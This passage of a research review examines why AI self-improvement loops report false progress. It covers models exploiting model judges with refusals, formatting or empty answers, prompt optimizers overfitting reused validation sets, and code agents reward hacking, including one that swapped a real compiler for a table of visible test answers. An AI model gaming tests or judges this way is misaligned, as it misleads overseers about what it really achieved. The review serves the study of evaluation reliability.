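The refusals still got high scores after the researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick, and they also got high scores from a judge that had no connection to the training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It scored lower, at 39%, on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar trick to score 91% and 86% on the two parts. It invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

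Models trained against the reasoning judges probably learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses because those judges had learned to imitate its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the resulting models fell again.

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers was a poor predictor of these differences. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the 4B judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85.9, and the one trained on scores alone reached 85.1. A 14B judge that didn't reason but had a rubric scored 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, yet the models trained against it deteriorated.

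Many studies rely on a stronger judge to detect false progress. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, tracks training with a stronger judge from a different model family, but cautions that this judge "is not ground truth". According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work had warned that gains measured by a model grading itself against a rubric may not transfer to stronger evaluators. In the case of the refusals, however, the gain transferred to two stronger judges and was still false.

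### Judges that have the correct answer

A judge can be fooled even when it has a reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case in a series of 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. One run trained Qwen3-4B on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. After about 400 steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked as correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions used only for testing.

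Su checked a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer or its main words. Before training, those figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so the trained model had become no better at the questions. Testing on separate questions did not prevent inflated scores, because GPT-4o graded those too. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o's acceptance rate in this sample was so far below the 95% on the training curve.

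The model had started to use headings, bullet points, bold type and invented "key context" sections. To test whether formatting alone could sway the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure other models' answers without changing their content. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 points. But GPT-4o may know some of the correct answers, and Su doesn't report checking whether it had added them.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem hasn't recurred in many further runs. This suggests the shorter prompt works better, but only 1 of the 16 original runs had gone wrong with the long prompt.

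Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation of why some runs find a judge's weakness and others don't. The judges they studied sometimes accept an empty answer, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:", although they can see the correct answer. Training can reinforce such a trick only if the model happens to produce it and the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewards per training step is therefore

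answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × judge's false-positive rate for the trick.

If a model generates 256 answers per training step, a trick appears in 2% of them, and the judge passes 60% of those, the model is rewarded for the trick about three times per step.

The small Qwen model in the study almost never produced these tricks by itself (19 of 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues taught it 14 tricks at chosen rates and then trained it against seven judges. In 12 of 21 runs on hard mathematics problems, the model came to exploit a trick. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the most expected rewards. The false-positive rate alone identified the right trick in only six of those 12 runs.

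None of the 12 runs on easy problems went wrong. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same question, so a reward has more influence when fewer of the eight answers receive it. An answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six. On a hard problem, an empty answer is often the only one the judge accepts, so it gets the larger weight.

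Accuracy was again a poor guide to whether a judge would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one run. The more accurate judge happened to accept the planted tricks more often.

Because the researchers planted the tricks, we can't infer from the 12 failures in 21 runs how often ordinary training goes wrong. Three runs without planted tricks went all 300 steps without failing. But the outcome depended on what the model happened to produce early in training, which may explain why Zhou's identical Gemma runs ended differently and why only one of Su's runs took off.

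### Loops whose gains held up

Some models trained on a judge's verdicts have really improved. In Simonds and colleagues' experiment with Countdown puzzles, a model that judged its own answers matched one rewarded by a checking program, but only with the most explicit of four judge prompts. The judge saw only the final expression, without any explanation that might have swayed it. Early in training, it rejected nearly all wrong answers under all four prompts, so a short trial would not have revealed that three of them would later fail.

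Simonds and colleagues also tried integration problems, where checking a solution is easier than finding one because the checker can differentiate it. On a set of simple integrals, the judge's error rates were around 10%. Its false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the model kept improving on a formal check.

In a harder test, a Qwen 2.5 model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 percentage points to 43%. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger model improved from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scores only 42% on the exam. The researchers graded the final answers by hand, so the judges can't have inflated these results. But the exam has only 20 problems, so the gains amount to roughly two problems for the first model and three for the second.

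Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Each task came with a program that checks whether the agent has completed it. The researchers used a judge's verdicts as the reward instead, but recorded the program's verdicts on the same attempts. Their own judge, SeekJudge, first writes a timeline of what changed on the screen at each step. It then asks specific questions about single screenshots until it has enough evidence. The table compares it with two earlier judges over 75 training steps, for agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B:

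| Judge used as the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the program's pass rate | Share of the reported rise that the program confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 69% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 63% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 17% |

All three loops made real progress, so none was self-confirming. But a developer who compared only the judges' own scores would have chosen CUAJudge, because its reported gain was more than twice SeekJudge's, even though its real gain was about half as large.

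On separate test tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained with the checking program's verdicts, averaged over two models and three applications (standard error 1.15 points). The checking program also scored the test tasks, which should have favored the agents trained on its verdicts.

Before training with SeekJudge, the researchers used the program's verdicts on about 1,000 attempts to set how the judge's ratings combine into a score. In one of the six settings, they repeated the training with a formula fitted to other labeled data instead, and test success was 36.5%. It was 38.8% with the original formula and 30.4% with training on the program's verdicts.

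A model's judgment of its own work can also become more accurate during training. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent identified its own problematic steps, and GPT-5.5 independently checked whether it was right. The agent's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. These self-judgments had only a small weight alongside a reliable reward for completing the task, so the result supports using self-judgment to supplement outside evidence.

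### Why some loops succeed

The successful loops all used a trusted outside signal at some stage. Simonds and colleagues used a checking program to find the prompt that worked on Countdown, Wan and colleagues calibrated their judge on labeled attempts, and the agent in StraTA learned mainly from whether it completed the task. Zhou's repaired reward comes closest to working without one, but it did not change accuracy.

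Success also depended on how the judge reached its verdict. Evaluating an arithmetic expression or finding the decisive screenshot gives a judge evidence that persuasive writing can't easily change. The judge has to be able to check the solution, but GPT-4o's results on integration suggest that it doesn't always have to be able to solve the problem. A judge that has the correct answer may still fail to check the solution against it, as when the judges studied by Su and by Lyu and colleagues accepted bullet points and brackets.

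Difficult tasks allow more false progress, but they don't make it inevitable. The agents trained with SeekJudge failed about 70% of their test tasks, but most of the progress measured by the judge's scores on the training tasks was real.

These comparisons between studies are rough because the models, tasks and training methods differ. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt on Countdown, the reward in Zhou's control or the problem difficulty in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

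The successful loops also trained for fewer steps, which may make their results look better than they would after longer training. Su's model learned its trick after about 400 steps, and the Llama model's refusals began to raise its scores after 700 or more. Training with SeekJudge stopped after 75. Steps vary in size between studies, but by then SeekJudge's overstatement of the agents' success had already grown from 8 points to 12, and it might have grown further with longer training.

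## Experiments that select prompts and code on a reused benchmark

A self-improvement loop that grades every answer correctly can still show false progress if it keeps choosing versions on the same small test set. Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving school mathematics problems. Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question," and ran for 20 rounds.

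They preregistered the main study's design and hypotheses before the first run, but wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with nine arms for each and eight runs per arm. Three arms used the simple rule of accepting any measured gain, with selection sets of 16, 64 or 256 items. The other six used stricter acceptance rules, which didn't beat the simple rule over whole runs. The failed answers shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

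### What the loops reported and what they gained

The table gives the average results, in percentage points, for the loops that accepted any measured gain. The real gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on the 600 held-out items, and the excess is the loop's final score minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
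|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, question types | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, question types | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, bank messages | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, mathematics | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, bank messages. The bank-message loops with 16 items were self-confirming on average, because their own score rose by 12.5 points while their held-out accuracy didn't rise.

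The loops made false progress partly because they had few good proposals to choose from. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposal on held-out items. On the question-type task, most first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to propose rewrites made little difference.

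With 16 items, the average inflation in the incumbent's score grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points in the last ten, after subtracting any error in the starting instruction's score. With 256 items, the inflation was only 1.7 points in the last ten rounds. Using sixteen times as many items cut the noise in a score to a quarter, but the inflation fell to about an eighth. The winner's-curse formula predicts this larger drop, because real differences between proposals decide more of the choices when there is less noise.

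The data also fit lock-in, in which an incumbent that scored well by luck blocks later changes. With 16 items, the benchmark overstated the gain from changes accepted in the first round by 9.1 points. The formula predicted 9.0 on average, though it was off by several points in individual settings. For changes accepted later, against an incumbent already chosen on the same items, the benchmark overstated the gain by 5.2 points, while the formula predicted 9.7 for new items.

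Lock-in may even have helped by blocking harmful changes. In a small exploratory comparison with 64 items and three runs of each kind, loops that drew new items every round accepted more changes than loops that did not (33 versus 16), but gained fewer points (14.4 versus 21.3).

### Predictions that failed

A larger selection set did not reliably lead to larger real gains. On question types, the 1.5B model gained 10.5 points more with 256 items than with 16. But in mathematics, no arm gained more than 3.1 points, and the difference between the set sizes could easily be due to chance.

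The predicted decline in true quality didn't appear either. In exploratory runs on bank messages with 16 items, accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points over three runs, as it would if a loop kept accepting harmful changes that happened to score well. In the preregistered runs, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight loops ended below their starting point.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) had reported a clearer decline. Its loops rewrote the instructions of small Qwen models using a reused set of 40 items, and the results were audited on 120 separate questions. When no large improvement was available, the loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of those changes failed to raise audited accuracy, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. The models sampled their answers at random, so the same instruction could score differently each time. This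 may explain why the loops accepted so many more changes than Hu and Tang's.

In another test, ZayxShawn gave the models a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. The loops usually found this improvement, but they also accepted other changes, and 30% to 42% of all accepted changes were false. The false changes barely reduced the 1.5B model's performance on average, but they made the 3B model's results vary widely between runs. The percentages are rough because the audit used 120 questions, too few to distinguish a small real gain from none, and counted ties as false.

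### Starting from a good instruction

Large gains are easy when the starting instruction is a single vague sentence. The newer Qwen3.5-4B improved by 37 to 39 points on question types from such a start, but essentially all of the gain came in the first round. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from the final instruction of an earlier run, which is closer to the situation of a developer refining a system that already works.

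With 16 selection items, the reported gains from these loops were 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on bank messages, but scores on held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 selection items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the gains on held-out items were 4.3 and 1.8.

These are averages over only four runs each. Hu and Tang added four more after seeing the results, and the pattern held. Over all eight runs with 16 items, the reported gains were 14.8 and 11.7 points, and the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. The evidence that the larger set produces scores that better reflect real accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it leads to higher real accuracy, since the difference in real accuracy wasn't statistically significant in either batch alone.

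### Two prompt optimizers

The same problem appears in software that developers use to improve prompts. GEPA has a model examine failures, rewrite the instruction and add promising versions to a pool. At the end, it returns the version with the best score on a reused validation set. MIPROv2 instead writes a fixed set of candidate instructions at the start and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and a 27B Qwen model writing the instructions. The table compares the gain in the validation score with the real gain on the 600 held-out items, in points:

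| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, question types | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, question types | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, bank messages | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

An optimizer can produce a real gain even when the reported gain is inflated. GEPA's real gain on question types was about 19 points with either set, although the gain reported on the small set was twice as large. On mathematics, the model already solved 95% of the problems, so there was little room to improve.

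A small set also leaves more of the budget for search. All the GEPA runs in the table had the same budget of 1,000 scored answers. With 256 items per full evaluation, that allowed a pool of only about three candidates. Runs with 16 items made ten times as many rewriting attempts as those with 256, which may explain why the larger set didn't improve GEPA's real gains. MIPROv2 had almost the same candidate instructions to choose from with either set, and the larger set doubled its real gain on question types.

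More search on a small set made GEPA's reported gains less accurate. In new runs with 2,250 scored answers and 16 items, the reported gain on question types was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5. When GEPA started from its own best earlier program, the reported gain was 25.0 points on each of the two sorting tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. These results don't contradict GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets. The inflated figure is the validation score a developer sees while using the tool.

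Two other studies of prompt optimizers found less uniform results. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, nearly all of the gain carried over (2.6 of 2.9 points).

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), by contrast, the optimizer SkillOpt had a reported gain of 15.6 points on factual questions, but its score on held-out ones fell by 3.2. GEPA's two runs on mathematics produced real gains. When the optimizers started from a carefully written prompt instead, neither found anything better in about ten hours, which again suggests that much of the easy progress comes from repairing a poor starting prompt.

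### Code that passes the visible tests

Loops that improve code also check results automatically, usually by running tests or timing the program. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for an ICLR 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, describes thousands of such runs by researchers at the company Weco AI. In each run, an agent proposed edits for 100 steps and saw only a public score. The researchers then evaluated the result using a private score closer to real use.

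The task in the first benchmark, KernelBench, is to write faster kernels, which are small programs that perform one operation on a graphics chip. The public score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. ALE-Bench contains harder problems in scheduling, packing and similar areas. Its public score used a limited set of test cases, and its private score used the full set.

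The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score didn't. For agents without any added safeguard, the rates were:

| Model | KernelBench (43 tasks) | ALE-Bench (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Over all configurations, the rates were 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures for Gemini and Claude varied by 13 to 19 points, too much to rank the models. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a private one by 26.4 points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

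The other configurations asked the agent to review its own history for signs of reward hacking. On KernelBench, reviewing after 15% of its steps lowered the average hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not lower it. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work, so the improvement may be luck. Reviewing after every apparent improvement lowered the rate to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

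### Luck, exploitation and harder tests

The label "reward hacking" is too broad for these results. A real improvement to a kernel can make little measurable difference to a larger program. If an operation takes up 5% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 2.5%, which may be too little to detect in a noisy measurement. Under the researchers' rule, this useful kernel would then count as a hack, when it is really a transfer gap in the terms used earlier. On ALE-Bench, the public and private scores differ mainly in the number of test cases, so many of the failures may be due to ordinary luck or overfitting.

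Retesting on new items of the same kind shows when a version scored well by luck, but not when it exploited a weakness in the test. For example, a kernel that leaves out the calculations needed for training can pass any number of speed tests that never check for them. To catch it, someone would have to read the code or test it in a different way.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, gives an extreme example. An agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. At one point it had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The loop dropped the real compiler and kept this version, which looked up the answers without compiling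 anything and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together. In one database program, the commands for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups all passed their own tests, but a query that combined them failed. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

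The held-out tests in *SpecBench* are harder than the visible ones by design, so optimization against the visible tests isn't the only possible cause of a gap between the two scores. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues report results for a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had tuned on *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and its held-out failures came mainly from accepting invalid programs. A gap of about 15 points can therefore arise without any optimization against the visible tests. The median gap for compilers written by agents under one of the search methods was 55 points, and the comparison leaves a large part of that unexplained.

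Giving the agents visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database program but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. The database result is less impressive than it looks, because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments with agents that build machine-learning models for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In those experiments, choosing each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 points. The paper attributes the difference to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the same validation data. But picking the entry with the best test score also selects for luck on the test, so the comparison exaggerates how much the agents lost by relying on validation scores.

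Selecting on a score doesn't always encourage reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote an agent's code and used a numerical grade to decide which versions to keep. Later versions hacked the reward less often than earlier ones on kernel tasks that weren't used for selection. The experiment doesn't show which changes caused the decrease.

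### Evolved agents against equal spending

A loop can also appear to improve an agent when it has only given the agent more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in loops that rewrite an agent's scaffold, or harness (its prompts, tools, memory and control code). The tests used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method had a budget of five attempts per task.

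Without access to the tests, the starting scaffold solved 68.2% of the tasks on average in one attempt. When the model made five separate attempts and chose the one it judged best, the average rose to 72.3%. After five rounds of rewriting the scaffold, the average was lower than either, at 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

The methods did better when they could see test results, but their ranking was similar. At least one of five separate attempts passed on 82.0% of tasks, compared with 79.0% for the attempts made while rewriting the scaffold. When the agent revised its own solution after each failure, it solved 87.1%. A single attempt with the best rewritten scaffold solved 69.7%, only 2.1 points more than a single attempt with the original scaffold, even though the loop had selected the rewritten one on the same tasks.

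To see whether the scaffolds helped on other tasks, Wang and colleagues evolved them on 45 tasks, chose the best on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution. There was no large reusable improvement, but a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed with only 34 test tasks and two runs per model. Choosing the best scaffold on 10 tasks is also imprecise, since each task is worth 10 percentage points in a single run.

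Rewriting the scaffold did raise scores in long games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools during play, with the same number of actions. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were smaller in a second set of games, where Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 6.4 points and GPT-5.4 by 3.9.

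Wang and colleagues suggest that the games left more room for improvement and gave more detailed feedback than Terminal-Bench. The agents wrote new tools that helped them solve some games, so extra attempts can't fully explain the improvement. But each scaffold was adapted to the game it was scored on, and these experiments didn't test whether it would help with other games.

Equal spending also matters when the score itself is not in dispute. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares ways of searching for programs that find the best numerical bound in nine problems. When each method had $20 per result, simply asking a model for many independent solutions matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and asking for solutions in sequence did so on six.

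### How much depends on the run and the order of tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write down lessons after each task and consult them later. The agents did tasks on websites, using GPT-5-mini and one of two published memory methods. They received the true result of every task, so a judge's errors could not mislead them. The researchers ran each experiment three times, whereas earlier studies had usually reported a single run.

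Even without memory, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points on 180 tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. With a memory method called ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. Across both methods and 12 groups of tasks, the gap grew in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of those it grew by more than half.

The evidence that memory amplifies randomness is suggestive but weak, because three runs give a poor estimate of spread. If memory made no difference and the results followed a normal distribution, about 7 of the 24 cases would still show spread increasing by more than half. Whether or not memory amplifies randomness, a developer who runs such a loop once can easily mistake a difference of several points between runs for an improvement.

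The order of the tasks also mattered. In the usual order of WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which was within the range of chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. The usual order starts with easier tasks, so the agents had gathered useful lessons before they reached the hard ones, but people using an agent would not arrange their requests that way.

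Many of the lessons were plausible but wrong for the setting, such as advice to use programming interfaces that the agents couldn't access. Clearer instructions and more detailed feedback recovered 31% of the loss in the shuffled orders, but the agents still did worse than they did without memory.

Even correct grading could reinforce a bad method. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest line across a sphere. The estimate was sometimes close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method and used it again in place of the site's route planner. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks.

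## Experiments that score the same gain under new conditions

Finding a transfer gap requires measuring the same change twice, once on the loop's own tasks and once under conditions the loop has never used. Huang and colleagues made both measurements in each round in *Keep or Roll Back?*, for models that control robot arms and cars.

Their framework, SealedLoop, has two judges. The judge inside the loop chooses the training data and reports a gain for each new version. The sealed judge scores the same version on data kept out of training. Huang and colleagues ran each loop several times, using either the inside judge or the sealed judge to select which versions to keep. In both cases, a statistical test compared the new version with the old one until it found a clear gain or loss or ran out of comparisons. The loop kept the new version only if the gain was clear. Both judges scored every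 version in every run. The researchers also computed the true score on the loop's own data, which let them split each false gain into judge error and transfer gap.

### Robot arms

The robot loops ran in a simulator, where an arm had to put soup, cream cheese or barbecue sauce in a basket. The starting models succeeded in 49% to 75% of attempts, depending on the object. In each round, the model made 300 new attempts, and a classifier labeled each one a success or failure from the final camera images. The model then trained on the attempts labeled as successes, and the classifier retrained on its own labels. The sealed judge was the simulator's exact check for task success.

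In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. In the examples Huang and colleagues show, the attempt ended with the gripper still holding the can at the edge of the basket, which looks almost the same as a success. A copy of the classifier from before the loop also accepted these examples, so the model was exploiting a weakness that predated the loop. Retraining caused a different fault. After a round with no failures to learn from, the classifier accepted all 36 of the next version's failures.

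Few of these errors led to a wrong decision. Over 45 rounds in which the classifier decided which versions to keep, the loops kept 13, one of which was worse than its predecessor, and discarded three real improvements. When the sealed judge decided, they kept 12. On the usual starting positions, success rates rose by an average of 18 percentage points under the sealed judge and 21 under the classifier, so sealing the judge did not visibly improve the final models.

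Both gains shrank when the objects started in new positions, to 6 points under the sealed judge and 2 under the classifier. One classifier-run loop ended 13 points below its starting model. Huang and colleagues attribute the false gains in the robot loops to judge error alone, but that conclusion follows from their design, because the sealed judge's test conditions came from the same distribution as the loop's. When they moved the objects, a transfer gap appeared here as well, even under the sealed judge.

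Using a stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues had five general-purpose models grade the recorded attempts. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted only 3% of the 196 misleading failures, but it rejected 31% of the real successes across all the recordings. In 38 rounds, the classifier led to the same decision as the simulator's exact check 35 times, while each of the five models did so at most 27 times.

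### Simulated driving

The driving loops used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned routes from 0 to 1 on recorded drives, using rules about collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The loops had data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed judge scored each version of the model on drives from Boston. In each round, the model proposed 20 routes for each of 20,000 camera frames. A learned critic picked the route with the highest predicted score for each frame, and the model trained on these picks and on recorded human driving.

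None of the 45 versions in the main runs showed a clear gain in Boston. The critic kept three, and all three scored lower there than the versions they replaced. In 10 of the 45 rounds, the critic reported a gain where the sealed judge found a loss, compared with only 5 of 90 rounds in the robot loops.

Three control runs, which started from a publicly released model, show the transfer gap most clearly. Their 15 versions really improved on the loop's own evaluation frames, by 0.047 to 0.058, but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Even with the exact score of every frame it was given, the loop's judge would have kept 8 of the 15.

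This result applies only to the control runs. In the main runs, an error-free judge inside the loop would have kept none of the 45 versions. In the control runs, the real critic rejected 13 of the 15 versions because it underestimated how much they had improved on the loop's own frames. This judge error happened to protect the loop from the transfer gap, because a more accurate critic would have kept more harmful versions.

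The unfamiliar city explains only part of the loss. Huang and colleagues also scored the control versions on new drives from the three training cities, where the versions lost 0.038 to 0.064. About 70% of the drop between the loop's own frames and Boston therefore appeared without a change of city. In the main runs, the median loss was 0.054 both on the new drives and in Boston. One possible reason is that the loop's evaluation frames in the main runs came from drives that had also supplied training frames for the starting model. An error-free judge using new drives from the same cities would have kept none of the 60 versions, so catching these false gains did not require data from a distant city.

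The training method was also at fault. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on the proposed route with the highest true score for each frame. Its score in Boston still fell by 0.008 to 0.108, depending on the training settings. Better selection could prevent harm in these driving runs, but there were no real improvements to select.

### A driving loop with real gains to keep

Huang and colleagues therefore built another loop, in which the model started with less training and imitated recorded human driving on 20,000 new frames per round. They ran it with three different judges in charge:

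| Judge that decided what to keep | Average final score in Boston |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.638 |
| Learned critic inside the loop | 0.649 |
| Sealed judge in Boston | 0.674 |
| Error-free judge on the loop's own frames | 0.689 |

Eleven of the 32 new versions were first improvements on the starting model, with gains of 0.029 to 0.043 in Boston. The sealed judge accepted all eleven, but the critic accepted only one. By rejecting the other ten, the critic made the loop miss real progress rather than record false progress.

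The best final score came from using the error-free judge inside the loop, although that kind of judge would have kept harmful versions in the control runs. The other 21 versions built on one that a loop had already accepted, and their effects in Boston ranged from a loss of 0.004 to a gain of 0.017. The error-free judge accepted 12 of the 21, but none showed a clear enough gain on the sealed test to be accepted. Evidence from inside the loop was good enough when gains carried over to new conditions, but it could not show whether they would.

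The sealed test was also conservative in a wider check of 76 pairs of driving models, where the researchers already knew how the models in each pair compared in Boston. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses.

### Six pairs of drives on a real road

The last experiment used a full-size electric van to test one published improvement. ReCogDrive is a driving model with two released versions, one trained by imitating human drivers and the other trained further with the simulator's score as its reward. In the simulator, the first version scored 0.861 and the second 0.904.

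The main route was 144 meters long and included a left curve. The two versions drove it one after the other in random order, at up to 4 meters per second. A safety driver who didn't know which version was driving took over when necessary. Each drive's score was the share of the route completed before any takeover. The safety driver guessed the version correctly after only 2 of the 12 drives, so the blinding seems to have worked.

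Neither version completed the route. Both steered toward the inner curb, and the driver always took over in the first half of the curve, after an average of 41 meters for the imitation version and 52 for the further-trained version. The further-trained version drove farther in all six pairs, by margins of about 1 to 27 meters. If the two versions were equally good, the probability of it winning all six would be 1/64, or 1.6%.

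The six pairs support little beyond the direction of the simulated gain on this curve. The sequential test, which estimates the size of the difference, was undecided, with a range from −50% to +57% of the route. Both versions completed all three of their drives on a straight road, and a right-hand curve had only one pair. The experiment compared two finished models, both of which failed at the same maneuver, and didn't run a self-improvement loop on the road.

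### Agents for professional work

Similar gaps appear in loops that rewrite a language-model agent's harness. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, compared four earlier methods, an unrestricted loop of their own, and RRSI, which limits the number of edits per proposal, blocks edits tailored to particular tasks and rejects costly changes that bring too little benefit. The loops used 120 tasks from a benchmark of legal work, with another 40 set aside. The researchers then ran the finished agents on three other benchmarks of professional tasks, including *GDPval*. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agent throughout.

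| Harness | Loop's legal tasks | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Unrestricted loop | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The two methods with the highest development scores gained a point or less on the other benchmarks. RRSI had the smallest development gain but by far the largest gain on the other benchmarks. AHE and TTHE scored below the starting version on those benchmarks, although AHE's half-point loss could be due to chance.

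The measured gap between methods depends on where the held-out items come from. On new legal tasks (middle column), all six methods gained 1.6 to 2.3 points, and the unrestricted loop was only 0.3 points behind RRSI, compared with 3.3 points behind on the other benchmarks. An audit that used only new tasks from the same benchmark would have confirmed a gain for every method but missed the largest difference between them.

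Model judges graded the legal tasks and at least two of the three other benchmarks, so some of these gains could reflect the judges' preferences. Xia and colleagues therefore ran RRSI on engineering design tasks, which a simulator grades. RRSI gained 4.9 points on the loop's tasks and 4.3 on a separate benchmark, and a judge's preferences can't explain those gains. But this test didn't include the unrestricted loop, so it doesn't show whether that loop's poor transfer on professional work would also occur with exact grading.

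### Coding agents

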